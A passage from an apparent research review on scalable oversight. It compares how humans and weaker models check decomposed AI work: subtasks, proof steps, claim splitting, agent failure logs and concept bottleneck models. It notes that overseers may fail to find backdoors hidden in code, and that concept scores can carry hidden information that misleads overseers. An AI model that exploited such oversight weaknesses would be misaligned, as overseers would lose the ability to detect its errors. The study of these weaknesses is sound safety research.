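Some of these forms steered raters towards a particular answer. In one task, a user had asked whether music can have bad effects, and the rater had to guess which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. All three unaided raters chose that reply, as the user had. Gemini's subtasks were to decide whether the user had mentioned a film, whether the reply contained an irrelevant reference and which reply was better overall. Gemini's suggested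 answers were that the user hadn't mentioned a film, that the reference was irrelevant and that the other reply was better. Each was marked as 100 per cent certain, and all three raters agreed with them. The last subtask was the original question with an answer attached. Shi and colleagues point out that neither the raters nor Gemini saw the earlier conversation, where the film may have come up, so choosing the other reply wasn't necessarily bad reasoning.

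A step filled in by the model can also mislead people when the model's final answer is right. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the raters saw only its sub-questions and some partial answers. Each rater started from a different name and birth year that Gemini had supplied, and each ended with a different wrong director. One rater saw Refn's name in the first round and abandoned it in the second.

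Other researchers have found that people defer to suggested answers in simpler work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables that an AI system had already labelled. They had a slight tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work, and those who liked AI less were more accurate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that online workers were more likely to choose labels a model suggested in a task with no clear right answer. The researchers don't know whether experts would do this less. If experts would, suggested answers could widen the gap between skilled and less skilled overseers.

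Xu and colleagues did not see this pattern with subtasks. On questions the model got wrong, individual raters were right 19 per cent of the time unaided and 21 per cent with subtasks. They attribute this to raters answering without seeing the model's answers, but elsewhere they describe an interface that displayed those answers. Raters did defer to the model when shown its two most likely answers, adopting a suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

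One possible remedy is to show raters the model's evidence but hide its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), cited by Shi and colleagues, reports a fact-checking experiment in which raters relied on the model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. Another idea is to have raters commit to an answer before they see any advice. Neither approach has been tested with subtasks.

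The size of the drop in corrections is uncertain. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so they treat the differences as observational. For the robot plans, 11 people made about 175 judgements each unaided, while 43 people made about 45 each with subtasks. The unaided raters may have been better at the task from the start or had more practice. On fact search and the cultural questions, the Gemini that filled in the subtasks could not search the web, but the Gemini used for comparison could, so raters may have seen worse answers than the ones used for comparison.

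Small technical faults could also produce or hide an effect of this size. The program that read the answers to the cultural questions at first discarded 26 per cent of unaided raters' answers because of how they were typed, but almost none from raters with subtasks. This fault created most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset until Shi and colleagues corrected it.

Each kind of help also came from only one model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of subtasks from the effect of using Gemini. The raters received instructions, but the paper describes no training in how to check a model's work. Neither experiment included experts, so they don't show whether subtasks narrow the gap in skill.

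The damage also depends on how the raters' answers are used. Shi and colleagues simulated a system that kept Gemini's answer unless the rater was more confident. The loss on Gemini's errors shrank to 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. But this system kept Gemini's answer on 60 to 70 per cent of questions, so it already excluded many corrections that people could have made.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

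Work can also be divided by field of expertise, so that each person sees the whole question but answers only for their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents such a method for questions too broad for any one expert. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't heart disease.

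Suppose each question has four possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The organisers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the correct answer is in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. With 1,200 questions, the organisers can expect about 300 yeses and 900 noes.

The noes are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is. When the system is right, its answer never clashes with a no. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random, so they clash a third of the time. Each clash therefore stands for about three errors. If the system's answers clash with 90 of the 900 noes, it has made about 270 errors and is about 70 per cent accurate. With *K* possible answers, and *q* for the share of noes that the system's answers avoid,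 the estimate is:

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Here that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The yeses provide a second estimate. If the system is right on 222 of the 300, that estimate is 74 per cent. Yin and colleagues average the two, giving more weight to the one with less random error. The standard errors are about 2.5 points for the yeses and 3 points for the noes, so the yeses get 58 per cent of the weight. The combined estimate is 72.3 per cent, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

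A "no" answer is much less informative when there are many fields or the system is often wrong. Matching the precision of one "yes" takes 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A* "no" answers, where *K* is the number of fields and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is about four "no" answers with four fields and 70 per cent accuracy, but 71 with sixteen fields and 20 per cent accuracy.

The tests support this. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the full labels put accuracy at 70.4 per cent, the noes at 68.8 and the combination at 69.7, and the combination had the smallest random error. On 496 Japanese financial reports from sixteen industries, the noes alone gave an estimate of 11 per cent with a standard error of 16 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. Yin and colleagues also used scores based on noes to search automatically for good ways of arranging several calls to a model, and the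 resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on all three tests.

No specialists took part. The researchers generated the yeses and noes from answer keys, so the simulated specialists were never wrong. Real specialists would make mistakes, which the formula would multiply. With sixteen fields and a system that is 70 per cent accurate, the estimated accuracy would drop to about 60 per cent if one no in a hundred wrongly ruled out the correct answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that answers may be biased or uncertain and point to existing methods that might correct for this.

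The method is also designed to measure a system's overall accuracy rather than to find its individual errors. In the example, the 90 clashes reveal 90 definite mistakes, but about 180 others stay hidden among the answers that didn't clash. Someone checking a particular answer would do better to ask the specialist in the relevant field. If the system diagnoses heart disease, a reliable cardiologist can confirm or reject the diagnosis with one judgement. But when specialists are chosen at random, the same labels can be used to test any later system.

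Either way, the method needs someone with expertise in each field, though no one has to master all of them. It also assumes that exactly one of the listed answers is correct. Yin and colleagues suggest applying the method to software by asking the engineers for each component whether a bug comes from theirs. If the bug comes from a mismatch between two components, they might all truthfully say no.

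## Weaker models as checkers of single steps

Companies can't pay people to read every step an AI system takes, so other models have to do much of the checking, and these are often cheaper and weaker than the model that did the work. Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics, where solutions come in steps and experts can usually agree on which steps are wrong. To learn whether splitting a solution into steps helps a weak checker, researchers must also have the same checker judge the solution as a whole, and several of the best-known studies don't make this comparison.

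### Grading every step

In the best-known early study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained two kinds of model to grade solutions to maths problems. One learned only from whether the final answer was right, and the other learned from 800,000 steps that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. The second grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so a ten-step solution whose steps are each 98 per cent likely to be right scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

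Lightman and colleagues compared the graders by having each choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained grader chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, and did better than the answer-trained grader however many solutions they chose from. On recent school exams and competitions in maths and science, it chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the answer-trained grader. The two graders were trained on quite different data, but the step-trained grader also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical data for both.

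None of this tests modularity, because both graders read each solution from the beginning and differed only in what their training rewarded. There was no weaker overseer either, because the graders and the model that wrote the solutions all came from GPT-4. Choosing the best of many solutions is also easier than deciding whether a single one is sound, as the voters on Mechanical Turk showed.

The labels matter because a model trained on them relies on the skill of the people who wrote them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a grader trained on step labels estimated by a program did very badly at locating errors.

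### Finding the first wrong step

In a test that is now standard, a checker receives a solution in numbered steps and must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. The usual score combines the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, weighted towards the lower of the two. A checker that passes every solution therefore scores zero.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this test much harder in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Experts then spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 2.5 out of 100 on this set, compared with 58 on ProcessBench, an older and easier one.

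The table covers six of the 29 checkers. Its first two columns of figures give the detection and false-alarm rates for single steps, calculated from the averages that Pandit and colleagues publish.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Score for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 39 |
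| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 7% | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 2% | 2.5 |

GPT-5 was best at finding the first wrong step, with a score of 70. The weak checkers raised few false alarms because they flagged few steps at all. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a mid-sized open model accepted the step.

These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones would do better. Pandit and colleagues note that models that are better at solving hard problems also tend to be better checkers, and suggest that a checker may need some minimum of that ability. But the three models that wrote the solutions were usually better at marking their own steps than at getting them right, so a model may still be able to check some work it can't do.

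The checkers read each solution whole, and Pandit and colleagues worked out the verdict on it from the marks on its steps. They had no separate judgement of the unsplit solution, so we can't tell from their scores whether going step by step helps. In the closest comparison they made, they asked some checkers only to name the first wrong step, then asked the same checkers for a verdict on every step in turn. Asking for every verdict raised Gemini's score from 52 to 63 and GPT-5's from 70 to 76, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 21 to 12. There were exceptions in both directions, and the checkers could see the whole solution either way. Still, if attention to each step mainly helps models that were already good, it widens the gap between strong and weak checkers.

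Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this by having 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's skill at checking rose steadily with its skill at solving. On the easiest problems, extra skill stopped helping, and on the hardest, a strong checker was sometimes little better than a weak one because both failed. The models judged only whole solutions, so the results describe the problem that splitting work into steps is supposed to fix.

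### Proofs in pieces

Three later studies include the missing control, and all three find that some form of splitting helps. They use quite different methods of splitting and reach different conclusions about its drawbacks.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, first have a model check the whole proof. If it finds nothing, they tell it to look again, concentrating on the first half, then the second, then each quarter. One objection at any stage is enough to reject the proof. On 1,000 olympiad proofs graded by people, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66 to 82 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 8 to 15 per cent.

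Part of that gain must come from checking up to seven times, since each extra check can only add objections. Huang and colleagues therefore also had models reread the whole proof repeatedly under the same rule, and found that the version with halves and quarters caught more errors for the same amount of computation. False alarms rise less than they would if the seven checks were independent. In that case, if each check rejected 8 per cent of sound proofs, together they would reject about 45 per cent.

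This method improved error detection more in weaker models than in stronger ones, but it also led the weaker models to wrongly reject more sound proofs. Huang and colleagues examined some of these false alarms by hand.

| Checker | Real, serious error the graders had missed | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

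Most of the alarms from Gemini that had been marked false were correct, and the human graders were wrong. But 18 of the 20 from Qwen, the smallest of the four models, had no basis. When a model like Qwen detects more errors, it also raises many unfounded objections that only a more skilled reader can dismiss.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) put more effort into the interfaces. A model first rewrites the proof as blocks, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. It then checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block relies on are correct. Finally, a calibrating model reviews all the objections and decides which point to real mistakes in the original proof.

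One of their examples shows why stating the premises helps. An early part of an olympiad solution proves that a certain set cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later part treats this as proof of a stronger claim, that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. A set containing 3 and −5 satisfies the first claim but not the second. This is an interface error, the kind that checks of single modules are expected to miss. The rewritten block must state the earlier result exactly as proved, so the mismatch is visible inside the block.

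Using only GPT-5.4 mini, the method caught roughly 90 per cent of the wrong steps in the *Hard2Verify* solutions after eight runs, about as many as a judge reading the whole proof, and flagged 28 per cent fewer sound steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, it caught more errors than a judge reading the whole paper, though both missed around 40 per cent. The third test covered only 16 attempted proofs, which mathematicians had refereed. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 66 per cent of the 24 errors the referees had identified when it used the method, against 54 per cent when it read the proofs whole. About three-quarters of its objections were right in both cases.

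Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, which says more about modularity than the headline results do.

- When the model judged each original step by itself, it did worse on both detection and false alarms than when it judged the same step with the full solution in view. The marking scheme partly guaranteed this, since a step that inherits an earlier mistake counts as wrong and nobody can see an inheritance from inside one step.
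- Judging single steps with the full solution in view made the model cautious. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many wrong steps as one ordinary reading of the whole.
- Reading the rewritten proof in one go, with no separate checks of blocks, still beat reading the original. Some of the benefit therefore comes from clear writing.
- When the calibrating model had to accept every objection from the blocks without judging it, the method did worse than a plain reading of the whole proof.

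The last result weakens the case for relying on local checks alone. The checks helped when a judge could weigh them as evidence against the original proof, but treating them as verdicts was worse than not using them. Rewriting is also a risk, because a model that restates a proof can repair or introduce a flaw without notice. To guard against this, Barkallah and colleagues had the model compare every rewritten block with the full original proof, though omitting the comparison reduced accuracy only slightly.

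The clearest evidence about weak checkers comes from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used two modest models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, to stand in for overseers facing problems beyond their ability. In the first stage, the model divides a solution in two, divides the halves again, and looks for errors in the whole and in every piece, always with the complete solution in view. In the second stage, it receives one alleged error at a time, again with the complete solution, and judges whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the argument. Nie and colleagues reasoned that confirming a particular error should be easier than finding one.

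For comparison, the same models judged each whole solution 16 times and voted. The table gives detection rates when the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, whole | gpt-oss-120b, in pieces | GPT-5-mini, whole | GPT-5-mini, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 58% | 83% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| Research-level proofs | 36% | 58% | 43% | 60% |

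Both models caught more errors in every test, and gpt-oss-120b, the weaker of the two at judging whole solutions, improved more. On *Hard2Verify* the gap between them shrank from 14 percentage points to one. The claim about skill predicts this pattern, but the coffee-machine experiment showed the reverse. These results are weak evidence for a general rule, because two models of similar strength cover a narrow range of skill, and the gap on research-level proofs grew slightly at a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

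The figures are probably also higher than they would be in real use. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejecting a solution using the same solutions they tested it on, as Ought did with its film reviews, although they chose the voting method's cut-off the same way. The comparison also combines two changes, splitting solutions and confirming errors separately. They tested the effect of splitting by varying how finely the model divided a solution. Detection rose with finer division, and most of the gain had come by the second round.

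Even then, the expert still has many unsound proofs to catch. Suppose 100 attempts at a research problem include two sound proofs. Of the 98 unsound ones, gpt-oss-120b would pass about 63 to the expert if it voted on whole proofs and about 41 if it checked them in pieces. Nie and colleagues also used their method to find real mistakes in 11 mathematics papers by OpenAI's models, but they switched to the strongest models available for that work.

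### Texts split into claims

Fact-checkers who use language models often split the task too. One model breaks a text into short claims, another looks for evidence on each, and a program combines the verdicts. A claim such as "the plant opened in 1998" is easy to look up, so a small model may check it well even when it couldn't check a full paragraph.

In a made-up example, a passage reads, "The company opened a plant in Lyon in 1998. It closed two years later, after a fire." Taken alone, the second sentence doesn't make clear what closed. The splitter has to write "the Lyon plant closed in 2000", and if it writes "the company closed in 2000" instead, the checker will correctly reject a claim that the passage never made. The splitter may also leave out the fire, in which case the checker confirms both dates but nobody checks whether a fire was involved.

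Earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting claims into smaller ones improves fact-checking. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) tried to explain why by comparing checking with and without splitting. They found that smaller claims are easier to judge but splitting introduces errors of its own, so accuracy rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. Nie and colleagues cite this work as a reason for keeping the full problem and solution in view at every level.

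The two faults need different remedies. Showing the checker the original text restores lost context but gives the checker more to read. It helps less when the splitter leaves out what matters, as happened with the gardening questions in the deception experiment.

### Which agent failed, and at which step

An overseer of a team of agents may know that the result is bad and need to find out which agent caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred, and a model has to identify both.

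The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. The study tested three ways of reading a log: all at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake, much as the judge does in the prime-counting debate. Reading everything at once worked best for identifying the agent, and going step by step worked best for identifying the step. With whole-log reading as a control, the study shows that the value of checking single steps depends on what the overseer wants to know. Identifying the responsible agent may require seeing how its work fitted with everyone else's, while a particular slip is easier to see up close.

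Every log in Who&When records a failure, so the model doesn't have to decide whether anything went wrong. The scores measure how well it locates a known failure, not how often it raises false alarms.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model must find and classify the errors in 148 long records of agents at work. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent. It read each record whole, so the result doesn't show whether splitting the job would have helped. Both sets of scores come from early 2025, and current models would probably do much better.

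### Checkers of the same size

A weaker checker might still catch errors if it differs from the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests this with a method that takes little compute. A second model reads the first model's answer without writing anything, and the method measures how probable the answer's words are according to the second model. Low probability is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

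Gorbett and Jana score a signal by how often it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. A larger lead in ability for the second model did not improve the signal. The best pair, OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, scored 0.90, and these models are the same size but come from different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on such tasks a different model of similar ability is enough.

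"Peer" here means similar in size, not necessarily in ability. Qwen, the checker, was clearly the stronger model, getting 72 per cent of the exam right against OLMo's 56. In the two pairs within a point of each other on MMLU, the score was only 0.58. The data fit a more modest reading, in which the checker needs some advantage but a larger one adds little.

On TriviaQA, where models must supply a fact themselves, the checker's advantage did matter. With a passage to read from, pairs with a large gap scored 0.78 and pairs with a small gap 0.59. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the score was 0.42, worse than chance. If both models lack the same piece of knowledge, one model's errors aren't surprising to the other. The same shared blind spot undermined the calculation for three checkers, and using a model from a different family doesn't always remove it.

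On school maths problems, surprise scored just 0.62. A method that uses more compute, in which the second model solved the problem itself and compared answers, scored 0.90. This method works very well, but it requires a checker that can do the task, which a less skilled overseer by definition cannot. Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker weaker than the model it checked. Their checkers also always judged complete answers, so the results concern the choice of checker and not the effect of splitting a task into steps.

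### Wider gaps in ability

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how well oversight works as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. It treats oversight as a contest between two models and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent of the available points. The paper fits curves to four kinds of contest and estimates how often an overseer would win against a system rated 400 points higher.

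| Contest | Overseer wins |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

An overseer with the same handicap wins half the time in a debate but only one time in ten when it has to find something hidden in a program, so the form of the task can matter more than a moderate difference in strength. This gives some support to redesigning the overseer's job. But the four contests differ in many ways, and Engels and colleagues did not test any of them both with and without splitting the work. Nie and colleagues did make that comparison, but their checkers could already catch between a third and four-fifths of the errors without splitting. An overseer that starts at one in ten may have too little skill to recognise the error even when given the piece that contains it.

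## Whether trained modules do what their labels say

When a programmer writes a module called "count", anyone who can read its code can confirm that it counts. A trained module might not do what its name suggests, as Ought pointed out about MuZero's dynamics network. An overseer may then see a sensible intermediate result without knowing that the module also passes on other information, or that later modules ignore the result.

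### Modules called "find" and "count"

A neural module network answers a question by joining small trained networks, each named after its job. To decide whether "all the dogs are black" is true of a picture, it finds and counts the dogs, picks out and counts the black ones, and compares the two numbers. The "find" module gives each of many boxes in the picture a probability of containing a dog, so an overseer can see which boxes it chose. But developers typically train the modules together and reward only the right final answer.

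In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules' outputs match their names. Experts drew the correct boxes for every step of 536 examples, and the researchers scored the modules' boxes against these from 0 to 1, penalising both wrong and missed boxes. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposes boxes misses some objects. The basic network judged 71.2 per cent of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a network without modules (71.7 per cent), but its modules scored only 0.11.

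In one picture with two dogs, the "find" module missed one of them, apparently because it was also doing the "filter" module's job, but the final answer was still right. In another picture, "find" gave most of the boxes meaningless probabilities, and "count" still produced the correct number, three.

Part of the trouble was that "count" received the picture as well as the output of "find", so it could do the other modules' work itself. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a simpler counter that did not receive the picture. They also trained "find" and "filter" on other pictures with known correct boxes, and hid from each module the words meant for the others. Hiding the words matters because language networks mix each word's meaning with that of its neighbours. For example, one "find" module meant to find llamas selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence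 mentioned eating and none of them were eating.

| Version | Sentences judged correctly | Match with the experts' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simpler counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simpler counter, extra training | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Simpler counter, extra training, hidden words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The match improved a lot with a small loss of accuracy, but it remained far from 0.89. On questions about written passages, extra training on the modules' outputs improved the match without reducing accuracy. The match also varied by object, averaging 0.71 for dogs, which were common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins. An overseer who tested "find" only on dogs would therefore trust it too much.

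Wrong intermediate outputs can also lead an overseer to reject correct answers. An overseer who rejected every answer from the basic network that relied on a wrong step would have rejected most of its correct answers.

Newer systems avoid some of this by not training the modules together. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes two of them, ViperGPT and VisProg, which generate a program for each question that calls existing vision models. These models' labels are more trustworthy because their developers trained them for the labeled job rather than for the final answer. Errors occur instead in the program, which may contain a badly planned step or call a module that doesn't exist.

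Mistakes by single modules are also easier to see in these systems. In an example from *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), one step was to determine whether a laptop in a photograph was standing like a tent. It was, but the vision model assigned "yes" a probability of only 36 per cent, and the final answer was wrong. Anyone can catch the model's mistake by looking at the photograph.

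### Whether networks divide the work by themselves

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested whether modular networks learn a clean division of labour in training, which might let developers name the modules afterwards. They trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks. Each task mixed between 2 and 32 rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers. Each modular network had as many modules as its task had rules, so ideally each module would learn a different rule.

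The modules rarely divided the rules cleanly, with one module for each rule. Some went almost unused while others handled several rules, and the problem got worse as the number of rules grew. The modular networks usually outperformed networks without modules, but often only slightly. Assigning each rule to its own module improved performance considerably on tasks with many rules. The design could therefore support a clean division, but training on the final answer alone did not produce it. Telling the network which input identified the rule helped only a little.

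These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that other training methods might do better. Still, the modules' tasks were much easier than "find" and "filter", because the rules were separate by design.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a stricter design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network scores the input on a list of named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings. A second network computes the answer from those scores alone. An overseer can read the scores, correct one and see how the answer changes.

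Developers can train the two networks independently, with the second learning from the true concept values, or in sequence, with the second learning from the first one's scores. They can also train them jointly, rewarding both correct concepts and correct answers. Joint training encourages the first network to encode more information in a score than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage.

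Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common species of bird, A and B, and its only concept is "striped chest". Both species have striped chests. They differ in the shape of the tail, which is not on the list, so the true concept value is "yes" for every bird and is no help at all. But in joint training the first network can learn to give birds of species A a score of 0.62 and birds of species B a score of 0.58. The second network multiplies the score by 50, subtracts 30, and answers A if the result is positive:

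- 50 × 0.62 − 30 = 1, so the answer is A.
- 50 × 0.58 − 30 = −1, so the answer is B.

The model is always right. An overseer sees "striped chest: yes" both times, which is true, but cannot see that the tail decided the answer. If the overseer confirms the stripes by setting the score to 1, the result is 20 and the answer is A for every bird. This truthful correction makes the answer wrong for every bird of species B.

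*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines this kind of leakage as occurring when the model's score for a concept (Ĉ) gives more information (I) about the answer (Y) than the true concept (C) does: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). In the bird example, the score gives one bit of information about the species, and the true concept gives none.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten medical concepts at a time and compared each with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictors' typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades. The jointly trained models' error was only 0.44 to 0.50, although a single concept should have given them less information than that accuracy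 required. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so removing nine made little difference. Independently trained models did about as well as the true values allowed, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

They also used standard methods to estimate which parts of a picture a score depends on, and found that the score for a bird's leg colour did not depend on the leg. The researchers admit that these methods may be unreliable here, but there is a plausible explanation for the result. Every training picture of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can get the leg colour right without using the part of the picture that shows the leg. An overseer who compares the score with the photograph will find it correct.

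Independent or sequential training doesn't remove all the extra information from the scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that was trained to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", before it was used for the final task. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true value was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It should have been right half the time, but was right 69 per cent of the time. The "is a 4" score, for example, depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance also gives some information about which other digit it is.

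Another of their experiments used three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. Someone who knows only the first two concepts can be certain of the answer when they agree, but has to guess when they differ, which is half the time. The true values of those two concepts therefore rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A jointly trained model with only these two concepts reached 99.9 per cent, so its scores for them also contained information about the third.

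Mahinpei and colleagues tried several repairs. Adding spare, unlabelled scores did not reliably capture the missing concept, and when the scores were made statistically uncorrelated, each one could still predict other concepts. Rounding scores to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.62 and 0.58, but the team found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe the data surprisingly well.

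### Repairs, and corrections that do harm

Later methods do more to prevent leakage. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar and colleagues train the model so that each concept's internal representation is predictable from that concept alone. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on leakage, which reduced one measure of leakage by 30 per cent, from 0.208 to 0.145.

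*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by giving each picture the concept labels of another picture and retraining the model. A model that works only through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, so any accuracy above that is leakage. The paper's own new design showed no sign of leakage in this test.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model with almost no leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled values was right 73.3 per cent of the time. The second model was also trained to answer well when all its concepts had been corrected, and it gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts as the first. The argument is that an overseer gets a partial explanation from either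 model, so the more accurate one is preferable. That is reasonable for someone who wants good answers and can accept partial explanations, but less reassuring for someone looking for errors, who cannot inspect the 500 unlabelled values.

Overseers also rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested the effect of correcting 50 bird concepts one at a time, in many different orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 made the model slightly better on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. Their explanation is that the second network learns to use the concept scores, including their errors, together with the unlabelled values, so correcting a score without changing those values produces a combination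 that did not occur in training.

A new training penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent and the average size of the worst harm by 93 per cent. That average was already small, though the harm could be larger for a single picture. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers used true labels to strengthen the scores of all the concepts present in each bird picture. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent. For every 1,000 pictures, about 143 wrong answers became right and 76 right answers became wrong.

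The corrector's skill also matters, even when a task is divided into named concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares sources of corrections on an artificial benchmark about robots, using a model that is right 83.9 per cent of the time unaided. Perfect correction of at most one concept per robot raised this to 95.2 per cent, expert corrections to 89.8, and corrections by a language model only to 84.7.

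### What people do with concept displays

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other judged which of two species each sparrow was. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and some people also saw the six concepts behind its answer. The last two rows of the table show the detection and false-alarm rates for single concepts among people who could change the concepts.

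| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |

The detection rates are low even though the questions were as simple as whether a bird has a white throat. About a third of the people never changed anything, so the rest must have changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

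Seeing the concepts helped people judge the emails the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer were right on 55 per cent of these emails, and those who also saw concepts they could not change were right on 68 per cent. This is more encouraging than the experiment with Gemini's subtasks, in which people corrected fewer of the model's errors. On the sparrows the model got wrong, the differences between groups could have been due to chance. People who actually changed sparrow concepts were more accurate overall than those who saw only the answer, but they may have been more motivated.

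These experiments had two advantages that a real system might lack. The model's parts were trained independently, so leakage was less of a problem than it would be with joint training, and the researchers made sure that every concept was clearly visible in the sparrow pictures.

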